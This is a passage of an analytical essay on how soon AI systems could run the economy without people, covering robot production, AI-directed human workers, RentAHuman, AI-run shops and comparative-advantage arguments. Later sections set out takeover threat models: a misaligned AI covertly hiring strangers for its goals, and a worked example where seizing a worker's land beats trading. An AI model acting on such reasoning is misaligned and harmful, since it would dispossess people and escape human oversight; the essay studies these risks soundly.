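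That calculation depends on the robot lasting six weeks. Lee imagines one that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. In a week of continuous work it would save $5,040 in wages, about a sixth of its price, and the repair would have to cost less than those savings to be worthwhile. He contrasts it with a human body, which can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in all sorts of conditions and heals when it is cut.

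Shipment figures don't show how many robots are still at work a year later, because they only count robots that leave the factory. AgiBot, the largest maker, has built 20,000 humanoids in all. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company said that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype.

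A rough projection shows how much the number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will pass 510,000 a year by 2030, after growing by nearly 95% annually. If they kept growing at that rate, makers would ship about 55 million robots in 2037. If each robot lasted three years, about 97 million would be at work at the end of that year, close to the 100 million that Lee treats as the low end of what AI would need to replace people. If each lasted a week, only about a million would be working at any time. Robots do not have to last as long as the human body for their numbers to become very large, but they do have to last much longer than in Lee's example.

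### The last 1% of each job

Humanoids compete with simpler machines as well as with people. Lee argues that for most tasks, a robot bolted to a factory floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid and break down less often, as long as someone puts a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and then expand the whole operation. An economy could become enormously productive this way and still stop immediately without people.

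Collier thought that chip factories would be an exception, because running them without staff would be so profitable. Lee was not sure that staffing is what limits the factories. He assumes that most routine tasks there are already automated, and that people remain because repairing the machines takes very specific knowledge. Cotra replied that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, so anyone who could staff new factories with machines would profit. She therefore expects developers to train AI on the staff's tacit knowledge, and Lee agreed that they would try.

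Many jobs further up the supply chain offer no such reward, so few companies would pay to train a special robot for one obscure component. Cotra proposes general-purpose robots instead. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from one broad body of training data. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with general robots that can read a manual, do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

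The two views give very different odds that a long supply chain could run without people. If each of the 109 stages in Globaia's map of the AI supply chain independently had a 99% chance of running without people, the chance that all of them would do so would be 0.99^109, or about 33%. If Cotra is right, the chances are not independent, because a robot able to handle unfamiliar repairs at one stage could probably handle them at most of the others. A missing stage might also do no harm for years if there were large stocks of its product.

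In response to the objection that there would still be some tasks that AI can't do, Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good reason to think that a few such tasks would not prevent rapid growth, but it doesn't show that the economy could survive without people, because 5% of its tasks would be left undone.

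There is little sign yet that the AI production stack is shedding workers. TSMC's workforce is growing, and data-centre technicians are scarce. According to Counterpoint's shipment figures, fewer than 3,000 humanoid robots went into manufacturing of any kind in the first half of 2026, while TSMC alone has more than 90,000 employees. Specialised machines could be taking over tasks without changing any of these numbers, so Cotra wants a count of what people and robots each do at every step.

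### Robots that build robots

Robot output can grow only so fast while people run the factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They warn against extending the recent trend in humanoid production, because it starts from a tiny base and today's buyers mostly want robots for research or publicity. Extending it would put production at about 75 million in 2031.

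New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, but an American car plant could be converted in six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of these reducers. Current world output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought them.

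If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Denain and Rivière don't count any help from robots in building more robots, and they assume that human engineers and managers are in charge.

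Growth could become much faster once robots did this work themselves. The research group Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First, AI systems direct human workers, then autonomous machines build more of their own kind, and finally manufacturing becomes precise enough to place individual atoms. They argue that the case for self-reinforcing progress is stronger in physical industry than in software. They also discuss output doubling every week and the natural resources that would limit growth.

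A population of *N* robots that doubles every *T* years grows to *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. Counterpoint expects more than 100,000 humanoid robots to have been installed by 2027. Growing from 100,000 to 100 million would be a thousand-fold increase, or almost exactly ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from 100,000 to 100 million robots |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 weeks |
| 6 months | 5 years |
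| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |

Human-run factories could shorten the wait by supplying a larger starting stock. Growing from 10 million robots to 100 million takes only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling a year. The wait would be longer if robots wore out. If every robot could build one more each year but a tenth of the stock wore out annually, a thousand-fold increase would take nearly 11 years. If half wore out each year, it would take 17 years, and if each robot lasted just long enough to build its replacement, the population would never grow.

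Binder offers the most concrete estimate of the doubling time. He starts from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and from companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry uses. He then assumes that robots and chips replace all the workers and calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output.

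The economy in this model grows so much faster because it can reinvest nearly all its output. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building many more factories would achieve little with nobody to staff them. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would still double every 20 months. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ores would slow growth only a little. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

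These rates apply to an economy that is already fully automated. In Binder's simpler model of the transition, total production would take several years to double even if AGI arrived immediately, because the world has few autonomous robots and few spare machine tools to make them with. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The model also assumes that AI could take over every physical task, which Lee doubts. It is much better evidence about how fast self-sufficient AI could expand once it existed than about when it will exist.

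Some forecasters expect a faster transition. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments did in wartime. The wartime record suggests a slower pace. Denain and Rivière found that under wartime pressure, annual American fighter plane production went from 1.25 times the previous year's output to 2.8 times, and that the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Superintelligent planners might do better than wartime governments, but they would still start with the existing car plants and shortage of gears.

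### Routes that do without robots

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without millions of metal robots. She imagines highly intelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her January article suggests that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which would reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI civilisation of this kind would not need chip factories or the people who know how to run them.

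A reader replying to Forethought's *The industrial explosion* suggested breeding small animals such as fruit flies in huge numbers and merging them into large "biorobots" that could build ordinary mines and factories. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, and insects already rebuild their bodies when they turn from larvae into adults. But nobody knows how to do the merging, and the flies could not keep growing at that rate for long. A kilogram of flies that doubled every two days would weigh over a million tonnes after 60 days, and would need more than that weight in food to get there.

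Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to succeed. He adds that it might need biology because, unlike steel and plastic, the human body repairs itself. But he compares the task to building a bird. Aeroplanes surpass birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks the missing technology could take decades to develop, while Cotra is unwilling to give the fast version a very low probability. They disagree here about how quickly great intelligence can produce new technology, which data on the number of robots will not settle.

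### What would change their minds

Collier asked both debaters what they would expect to see in the next two or three years. For the robot route, Cotra named how fast companies make humanoid robots, how good robot hands are and how much general-purpose control improves. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency to come later. She would also expect machines to take over more tasks across the stack if her forecast were on track.

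Two of her signs have appeared. Production of humanoid robots has more than tripled in a year, and general models have become much better at controlling robot arms. Evidence on hands is mixed, because cheap grippers can do more than before but still fail at fine contact. Employment figures for mines, chip factories and power stations do not yet show machines taking over tasks there.

Lee said he would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number, even if the robots were unimpressive, would be a sign that he was wrong and that self-sufficiency could come relatively soon. That rise has begun, but he chose this sign because he assumed companies would buy humanoids as workers. In 2026 most buyers wanted them as performers, research equipment or sources of training data, so these sales are weaker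 evidence against his view than the same number of sales to warehouses would be.

Industrial demand for humanoid robots will soon provide a better test. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will account for 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026. If the share rises that far, and buyers order more after a year of breakdowns and repair bills, Lee's estimate of less than 10% within 20 years will be hard to defend.

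## People as the hands of AI systems

If AI systems learn to plan physical work and diagnose problems long before robots can do the work reliably, manual labour will stay scarce even as expertise becomes abundant. An AI could then direct a person step by step, watching through a camera the worker wears and giving instructions through an earpiece. Someone who had never opened a server could replace its power supply while the AI identified the part, pointed out the right screw and checked each step on the video.

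An electrician is paid both for knowing which wire to cut and for cutting it. If an AI supplies the knowledge, an employer only needs someone who can make the cut. An AI that could direct novices would still need people to do physical work, but it would depend much less on the experienced staff whose tacit knowledge now keeps chip factories and power stations running.

### Two versions of the idea

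Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, discussed this prospect in 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Bricken started from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines easily do things people find clever, such as adding large numbers, but struggle with movements people take for granted. He said that even opening a door was then very hard for a robot hand. In the extreme case, AI would do everything except physical work. People would become "human meat robots", wearing earphones and glasses while the AI drew a box around whatever they should pick up next.

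Douglas argued that once software is cheap, the most valuable thing people can do may be to act as very good robots. He did not claim that AI systems would want this. He expected the period to last only about a decade, because he thought robots lag mainly for lack of data. Programmers put their work on the internet, where models could learn from it, but nobody has recorded the everyday movements of a large share of the population. He still called it "a pretty terrible decade", since people would have lost their office jobs before AI had brought new medicines or material abundance. Patel disagreed. He thought the average person might be better off because human labour would complement AI, meaning that more AI would make people's work more valuable, as a crane does for its driver's work, and wages would rise.

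In their debate, Cotra asked Lee about a more extreme version, in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras on their heads keep an AI population going. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with earpieces, and that this would be possible a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand were enough, he argued, the AI could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

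The arithmetic supports Lee. Replacing a thousand robots a week would take 52,000 a year, close to the number of humanoids that makers are on course to ship in 2026, while replacing ten million a week would take 520 million a year. Cotra answered that millions of machines could do most of the work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee thought the gaps were scattered over too many places for so few people to cover.

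Lee and Douglas expect a gap of similar length between capable AI and capable robots, but they disagree about when it will start. Douglas said in 2025 that an AI able to take over an ordinary office job was very likely within two years and close to certain within five. If Lee's much longer forecast is right, a society in which AI directs human workers could still be decades away.

### Which jobs suit an earpiece

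AI can guide a worker most easily when the job is slow enough to talk through, visible on camera and simple to undo. Swapping a failed disk or reading a gauge would qualify, and connecting a cable in a crawl space that no robot can enter might too. With this guidance, data-centre operators could put new recruits to work sooner, but they would probably still want someone on site who could manage without it if the connection to the AI failed.

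A camera shows where a worker's fingers are but not how hard they press. It takes practice to feel that a bolt is about to shear or that a bearing has worn, and an AI that has never had the sensation may be unable to teach it. A lack of touch data would therefore hamper an AI instructor as well as a robot. But a human novice, unlike the robot, can tell the AI that something feels stiff.

Speech is also slow, and a skilled worker can make several small adjustments in the time it takes to describe one. Suppose a guided novice takes *k* times as long as a specialist. Hiring the novice is cheaper if *k* × (the novice's hourly wage + the hourly cost of guidance) is less than the specialist's hourly wage. With invented figures of $20 for the novice, $5 for guidance and $50 for the specialist, the novice is cheaper if they take less than twice as long as the specialist. But if a stopped machine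 in a chip factory costs €2,000 a minute, ten extra minutes would cost €20,000, far more than the saving on wages. Employers would therefore have the least reason to use guided novices in some of the places where AI systems most depend on human experts.

Trust is a harder problem on dangerous jobs because a novice, unlike an electrician, can't recognise and reject a bad instruction, and has to rely on the AI to know whether a wire is live. Insurers and regulators may require a qualified person for such work, which would remove much of the saving from using novices.

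Workers would also have to agree to take direction from an AI through a camera and earpiece, and Lee said he hoped they would not put up with it. Delivery drivers accept routes chosen by an app, but a camera that watches every movement is much more intrusive, and it also films customers and colleagues who may not have consented. Cotra and Lee cite no trials of AI-guided novices, so any estimate of how much training an earpiece could replace is still a guess.

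### A marketplace with few jobs

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical and online tasks. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks (Mehta and Deshkumar, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). By July it claimed more than 776,000 (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026, a legal commentary). In December its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had nearly stopped. The page doesn't give the number of completed or paid tasks.

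The best available evidence on completed work comes from the public listings. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 visible listings. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker in any of the places on offer, which is possible because a requester can close a listing by hand. Some listings offered hundreds of places for the same social-media action, so there were 12,049 places in total. The paper's breakdown implies that requesters had filled about 295 of them, most in nine listings that were mainly for social-media campaigns. Workers had sent 50,953 applications, or about 173 for each filled place.

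The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of listings offered less than $10. For one task, a researcher followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing. Both tried the site when it was new, so their experiences do not show that nobody gets paid.

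The market had grown by the end of May but was still small. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 listings that advertised a task, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 404 of them. Just under half of the 779 involved acting in the physical world. One rival site had a single listing and another had none. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, those two sites had four open jobs in total.

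It is unclear how many of the requesters were AI systems. About a third of the February listings arrived through channels built for software, though a person can use those too. In May, 72 of the 779 listings were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 676 as coming from a human. These labels are unreliable. In February the site marked 300 of its 303 listings as human, including every one that came through a software channel.

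Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75% called for physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label. We would expect this difference if AI agents pay people to do what they cannot do themselves. But the 72 listings came from only 20 requester names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, so a few unusual projects could account for the difference.

The company's early income was also small for its number of users. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the site of its investor Y Combinator, the founder reports 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. That is four cents a month per user, and it is the company's revenue, not workers' earnings. RentAHuman has shown that many people are willing to offer their labour to AI agents, but not that the agents have much work for them.

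### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has put AI agents in charge of shops with paid staff. Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, runs Andon Market in San Francisco. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. When Andon's café in Stockholm needed a barista, the agent there advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers.

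The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and instructs the staff through the messaging service Slack. It arranged the electricity supply and obtained permits for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that day-to-day management went badly. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs suspected that records of past orders had dropped out of the text the model could consider at once.

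About a month after opening in April, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was for setup, but sales did not recover. In November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). The San Francisco shop was also losing money and had no customers when a reporter visited, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026).

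These businesses had capable workers but poor management, the opposite of the shortage Bricken and Douglas imagined. But they are weak evidence about guided manual work, because a shop manager has to keep track of weeks of orders, while an AI guiding a repair can mostly focus on what the camera shows. The failures are more relevant to Lee's scenario, in which an AI makes every high-level decision for a society and would need to plan far better than Mona did.

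Luna has also had a worker dismissed. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

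### Hiring for an owner and hiring for itself

Luna chose the shop workers, but Andon Labs employs them and, according to Fortune, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. JURIST notes that the agents on RentAHuman also usually work for a company or a developer. In these cases the AI acts as a hiring manager for an owner who pays the wages, benefits from the work and can be sued.

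An AI hiring for itself would pay people to advance its own goals, with money it controlled. There is no clear case of this on RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posting parts of a larger job. They could not rule out that a person controlled the account. Even if the assistant acted without approval, it was probably trying to finish work its user had given it.

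Workers would find it difficult to tell the two cases apart, because they see the task but not its purpose, and the site's labels do not reliably identify software. A misaligned AI could therefore get physical help from people who had no wish to help it. This weakens AI Impacts' argument that an AI would struggle to win the cooperation of skilled workers scattered across many countries, since strangers paid for small tasks do not need to be loyal. The AI would still need money, and banks can freeze its accounts as long as people control the banks. RentAHuman's workers also completed far too little work in its early months to suggest that an AI could maintain a power grid through the site. An AI that had already taken power could use force instead of wages.

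### Proof and surveillance

Requesters on RentAHuman release payment only after approving proof of the work. In YeckehZaare's count of the 779 listings, 37% required photographs, 31% proof of identity and 27% video, while 19% required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. The posted price covers all of this, along with the time a worker spends finding tasks and waiting for answers. A $25 task that takes an hour to do and another hour to find and document pays $12.50 an hour.

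Earlier research reviewed by YeckehZaare found that workers whom software monitors more closely report less trust and more concern about privacy, and that some avoid tasks that track them. On RentAHuman, however, listings with heavier demands did not clearly attract fewer applications once the analysis accounted for how long each had been public. Applying is quick, so this is weak evidence of what people would tolerate all day. These findings also don't cover injuries or the pace of work.

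A head-mounted camera would allow much closer supervision than a photograph sent at the end of a job. The AI could stop a novice from touching a live wire, but it could also time every movement and give less work to anyone who paused. The camera could make a job safer or more exhausting, depending on what the employer told the AI to aim for and what the law allowed.

### Workers who train their replacements

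RentAHuman also pays people to produce data. According to its Y Combinator profile, its uses have included recording household chores for robot training and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The profile doesn't give the number of people recorded or their pay.

Directed workers would generate similar recordings as a by-product. Each job would produce a video of the worker's hands, along with a record of the AI's instructions and the result. Ten million people each working 2,000 hours a year would produce 20 billion hours of video a year. If Douglas is right that robots mainly lack recordings of ordinary movement, directed work would supply the missing data and help robots replace the workers sooner. Video alone would help much less if robots mainly lack touch or durable motors.

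Workers could reasonably claim extra pay for recordings that could help replace them. But individual workers would have little bargaining power, because a company would not need to record everyone. It could buy footage from those who accepted the lowest price, and the robots trained on it would also compete with the workers who had refused.

### Would scarce hands be well paid?

Workers who are easy to replace can still be paid well if employers need more of them than are available. If employers in a town need 1,000 people and only 900 want the jobs, they will bid wages up even if anyone can do the work, whereas wages will tend to fall if 1,100 people want the jobs. Patel's optimism therefore depends on AI increasing the demand for manual workers faster than it increases the number of people seeking that work.

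AI could increase both the demand for manual workers and the supply of them. Cheap designs for power stations, laboratories and houses would create work for anyone able to build them. But people who lost office jobs could also take up manual work guided by AI, with little training. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers are in offices and 40 do manual jobs. If AI takes over all the office work and everyone moves to manual jobs, there will be two and a half times as many manual workers, and wages will fall unless employers want at least two and a half times as much manual work at the old wage. Construction can't expand without machines, materials and permits, which take time to obtain, so if office jobs disappeared quickly, pay would probably fall at first even if it recovered later.

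Skilled manual workers could lose while unskilled ones gained. At the invented wages used earlier, a guided novice who took one and a half times as long as a specialist could do an hour of the specialist's work for $37.50. A specialist earning $50 an hour would have to accept less or move to jobs that depend on touch or speed, while the novice might earn more than before. Patel could then be right about the average person even if many electricians were worse off.

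Pay would also depend on where the work was. In February, 92% of RentAHuman's listings allowed remote work, so applicants competed with people in much of the world. Someone directed to repair a conveyor at a mine in Chile would compete only with people who could get to the mine. The long queues of applicants on RentAHuman are therefore a poor guide to what essential work at an isolated site would pay, though they do show how little bargaining power workers have when anyone with a phone can apply.

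Wages would also depend on competition between employers. If many companies had good guidance systems and needed workers, they would have to share some of the gain with workers through higher wages, but a company that controlled most of the jobs could keep wages low even when workers were scarce. Workers directed by AI would be especially exposed to this, because much of the skill would be in the employer's system and they couldn't take it with them when they left.

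Robots would eventually limit even a well-paid worker's wage. An employer has no reason to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job equally well, and higher wages would lead companies to spend more on developing that machine.

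## Whether AI systems would gain by trading with people

The cost of replacing a worker with a machine includes the price of buying and running the machine, plus the value of the best other work it could have done in that time, which economists call the opportunity cost. If an AI system could earn a great deal elsewhere, hiring a person might be cheaper even for a job that the AI does better.

A country has an absolute advantage in a good if it can produce the good with fewer resources than another country. It has a comparative advantage if it can produce the good at a lower opportunity cost, which is possible even if it is worse at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain if each specialises in the good where it has a comparative advantage and trades for the other.

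Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the theorem with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both goods. But Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. It makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, then swaps 15 of the hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's 60 buns. Each country gets the food it wanted for less work.

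The price in this example is two buns per hot dog, but both countries would gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25. Almost all the gain would go to Freedonia at a price near 1.5 and to Sylvania at a price near 2.25. The theorem proves that specialising produces a gain, but it does not determine how the countries divide it.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it gives people no protection from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. More hopeful writers usually start from the premise that there is a limit on how much AI there can be.

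### Why an AI's time might stay scarce

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) responds to technologists who are certain that their inventions will put many people out of work. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But AI needs computing power, which is limited at any given time, and human brains and muscles use none.

In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000 but gives up the $2,000 it could have produced as an engineer. If it does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200, so the human doctor keeps the job even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

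Smith says technologists often reply that he underestimates how cheap computing will become. He answers that more AI would make society richer and people would spend the new wealth, which would raise the value of AI's best uses. Someone would still have to choose where to use AI, and the least valuable jobs would go to people.

This answer shows that an AI's time will always have some opportunity cost, but not that the cost will stay high. In Smith's example, the patient sees a human doctor only as long as the next unit of computing power could be used for engineering work worth more than $1,000. If the supply of chips grows faster than the amount of such work, the next unit will be used for medicine, and the human doctor will have to compete with it.

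In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the argument to AI systems that act for themselves. They want the law to let such systems make contracts and own property, so that the systems gain more from trade than from conflict. This works only if people still have something to sell. An AI might trade for resources that people own, but only until it had bought them, so lasting trade would depend on the AI wanting human labour.

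Salib and Goldstein think that scarce training data and clumsy robot hands may keep people better than AI at some jobs for longer than many expect. They expect this absolute advantage to end eventually, after which trade would depend on comparative advantage.

Salib and Goldstein imagine a misaligned AI that values nothing except discovering prime numbers. It is better than people at everything, including the upkeep of its own computers. But any computing time it spends steering repair robots is time it can't spend on primes, so it may prefer to have a person do the repairs in exchange for something it can produce with little computing time, such as the formula for a vaccine. Because there are infinitely many primes, the AI would always have a use for more computing time. Salib and Goldstein conclude that this trade could continue however intelligent the AI became, provided that it remained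 short of some resource that people hardly use and had valuable uses for every extra unit. People could also receive a lot in return for their work, because working chips would be extremely valuable to such an AI.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok relies more on history in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). He points out that population growth, cities and global communications have brought ordinary workers into competition with huge numbers of people who are better than them at any task, yet the workers' incomes have risen. He attributes this to comparative advantage. A brilliant person can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so the assembly-line job goes to someone else.

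A month later, in *What about the horses*, Tabarrok wrote that wages had risen mostly because technology and investment in machines grew faster than the number of workers, and that comparative advantage was not the main reason after all. He finds this encouraging, since he expects AI to speed up both technology and investment. But it makes the history he cites weak evidence for the power of comparative advantage.

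### What happened to the horses

Ricardo's theorem assumes that both parties survive however little they earn, that neither can seize the other's goods, and that deals are easy to make. It also assumes that the weaker party doesn't use up anything the stronger one could put to better use. These assumptions are reasonable for two countries at peace, but they did not hold for working horses.

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). By 1958 there were fewer than 3.4 million (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). In 1959 there were fewer than 3 million, 89% below the peak (farm census, in USDA's *Horses and Mules*).

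Earlier machines had increased demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what the decline of horses implies for human workers, describes how railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

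The first tractors also left plenty of work for horses. They could plough but not work among growing crops, and a 1915 sales booklet told farmers they would always need to keep some horses for light jobs. In 1924 a tractor that could work between the rows went on sale. By 1940 general-purpose tractors like it made up 85% of tractor sales.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in something, and the essay uses an example to explain why that didn't save them. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or do five ton-miles of transport (moving one ton five miles, for instance). A tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up five ton-miles and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse should plough.

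Suppose a farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare haulage. The tractor alone would plough them in three-fifths of the day and then do 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time for 30 ton-miles. The horse adds ten ton-miles a day, twice what it could haul itself. But if keeping it costs more than ten ton-miles bring in, the farmer does better without it. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the horse is worth keeping.

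American farmers replaced horses with tractors even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Besides feed, a horse needed shelter, a vet and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers about 760 million hours of animal care a year.

The subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive, is the human equivalent of a horse's upkeep. Suppose an AI gains $15 a day from the work of someone who needs $20 a day for food and shelter. If the worker has savings or a pension, a wage of $10 a day leaves both sides better off. If the worker has no other means of support, no wage the AI would be willing to pay can keep them alive, although the theorem still holds.

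A 2026 Econlib article predicts that scarce computing power will keep people employed, but acknowledges that comparative advantage does not determine how people and AI systems divide the benefits of trade. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that comparative advantage does not determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

Tabarrok thinks people will fare better than horses did. He argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at every task, while AI systems will be far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. Commenters on his essay objected that horses could steer themselves, find their own food and recover from injuries, while engines could not. An uneven advantage also isn't enough to ensure that the horse is kept. In the tractor example, the farmer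 may get rid of the horse even though the tractor is five times better at ploughing and ten times better at transport.

His point about technology is more persuasive. Food has become very cheap, but farmers still earn a living because tractors let each of them produce much more. Unlike horses, people can operate new inventions, which could make their work more valuable, at least until the machines no longer need operators.

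Tabarrok also expects the owners of AI to spend some of their profits on things that people make. Horses never owned tractors, but if people own the AI, this spending could support wages. It would not help if AI systems kept the profits themselves. He describes his overall case as plausible and "not a mathematical deduction".

Another objection to Tabarrok's case is that AI systems are easy to copy. One commenter estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Wherever people were slightly better, a company could run more copies of the AI, much as factories could build engines faster than horses could breed. A shortage of chips would limit the number of copies, so this objection becomes stronger as the shortage eases.

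Horse numbers later recovered somewhat. Olmstead and Rhode cite a survey that counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States in 1999, more than 3.2 million of them on farms. But the jobs that remain, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require a horse. Some customers may similarly insist on a human musician or nurse, and an AI couldn't take those jobs however capable it was.

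### When taking the land pays better

A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for its feed. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that American horses and mules consumed the output of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Tractors let farmers use the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, so a farmer who gave up a horse saved on upkeep and gained land.

An AI might gain more by taking a person's land than by trading with them. Suppose a worker repairs an AI's computers and lives on a plot of land that grows their food. To use invented figures, the repairs save the AI computing time worth $100 a day, and the worker is paid goods worth $40, so the AI gains $60 a day from the trade. If the AI took the plot and covered it with solar panels, it would get electricity worth $120 a day after costs.

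| What the AI does | Its gain per day |
|---|---|
| Leaves the worker alone and does its own repairs | $0 |
| Hires the worker for $40 | $60 |
| Takes the plot and does its own repairs | $120 |

The AI gains more by trading with the worker than by doing without them, as Ricardo's theorem predicts, but it gains even more by taking the land. The worker could not keep the plot even by working for nothing, because free repairs are worth only $100 a day to the AI, which is less than it would gain from the land.

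Seizing land can be costly because people fight back and break things. If it cost the AI $30,000 to take the plot, the extra $60 a day would repay that in 500 days. Planning further ahead therefore does not always favour peace, because stolen land keeps producing every day, just as trade does. Trade would be the better choice if the land were worth less than $60 a day to the AI, or if people could make the theft expensive enough.

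*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a response to Yudkowsky, explains that Ricardo's model compares trade with self-sufficiency and leaves out conquest. In Ricardo's example, England needed 220 hours of work to supply itself with cloth and wine, and Portugal needed 170. Either could go back to supplying itself if the other offered bad terms. If England had conquered Portugal, its ruler would still have gained by giving each country the work that suited it best, but the ruler would have decided whether the Portuguese benefited. On this view, the theorem never applied to horses, because they did not agree to work for farmers and could not leave.

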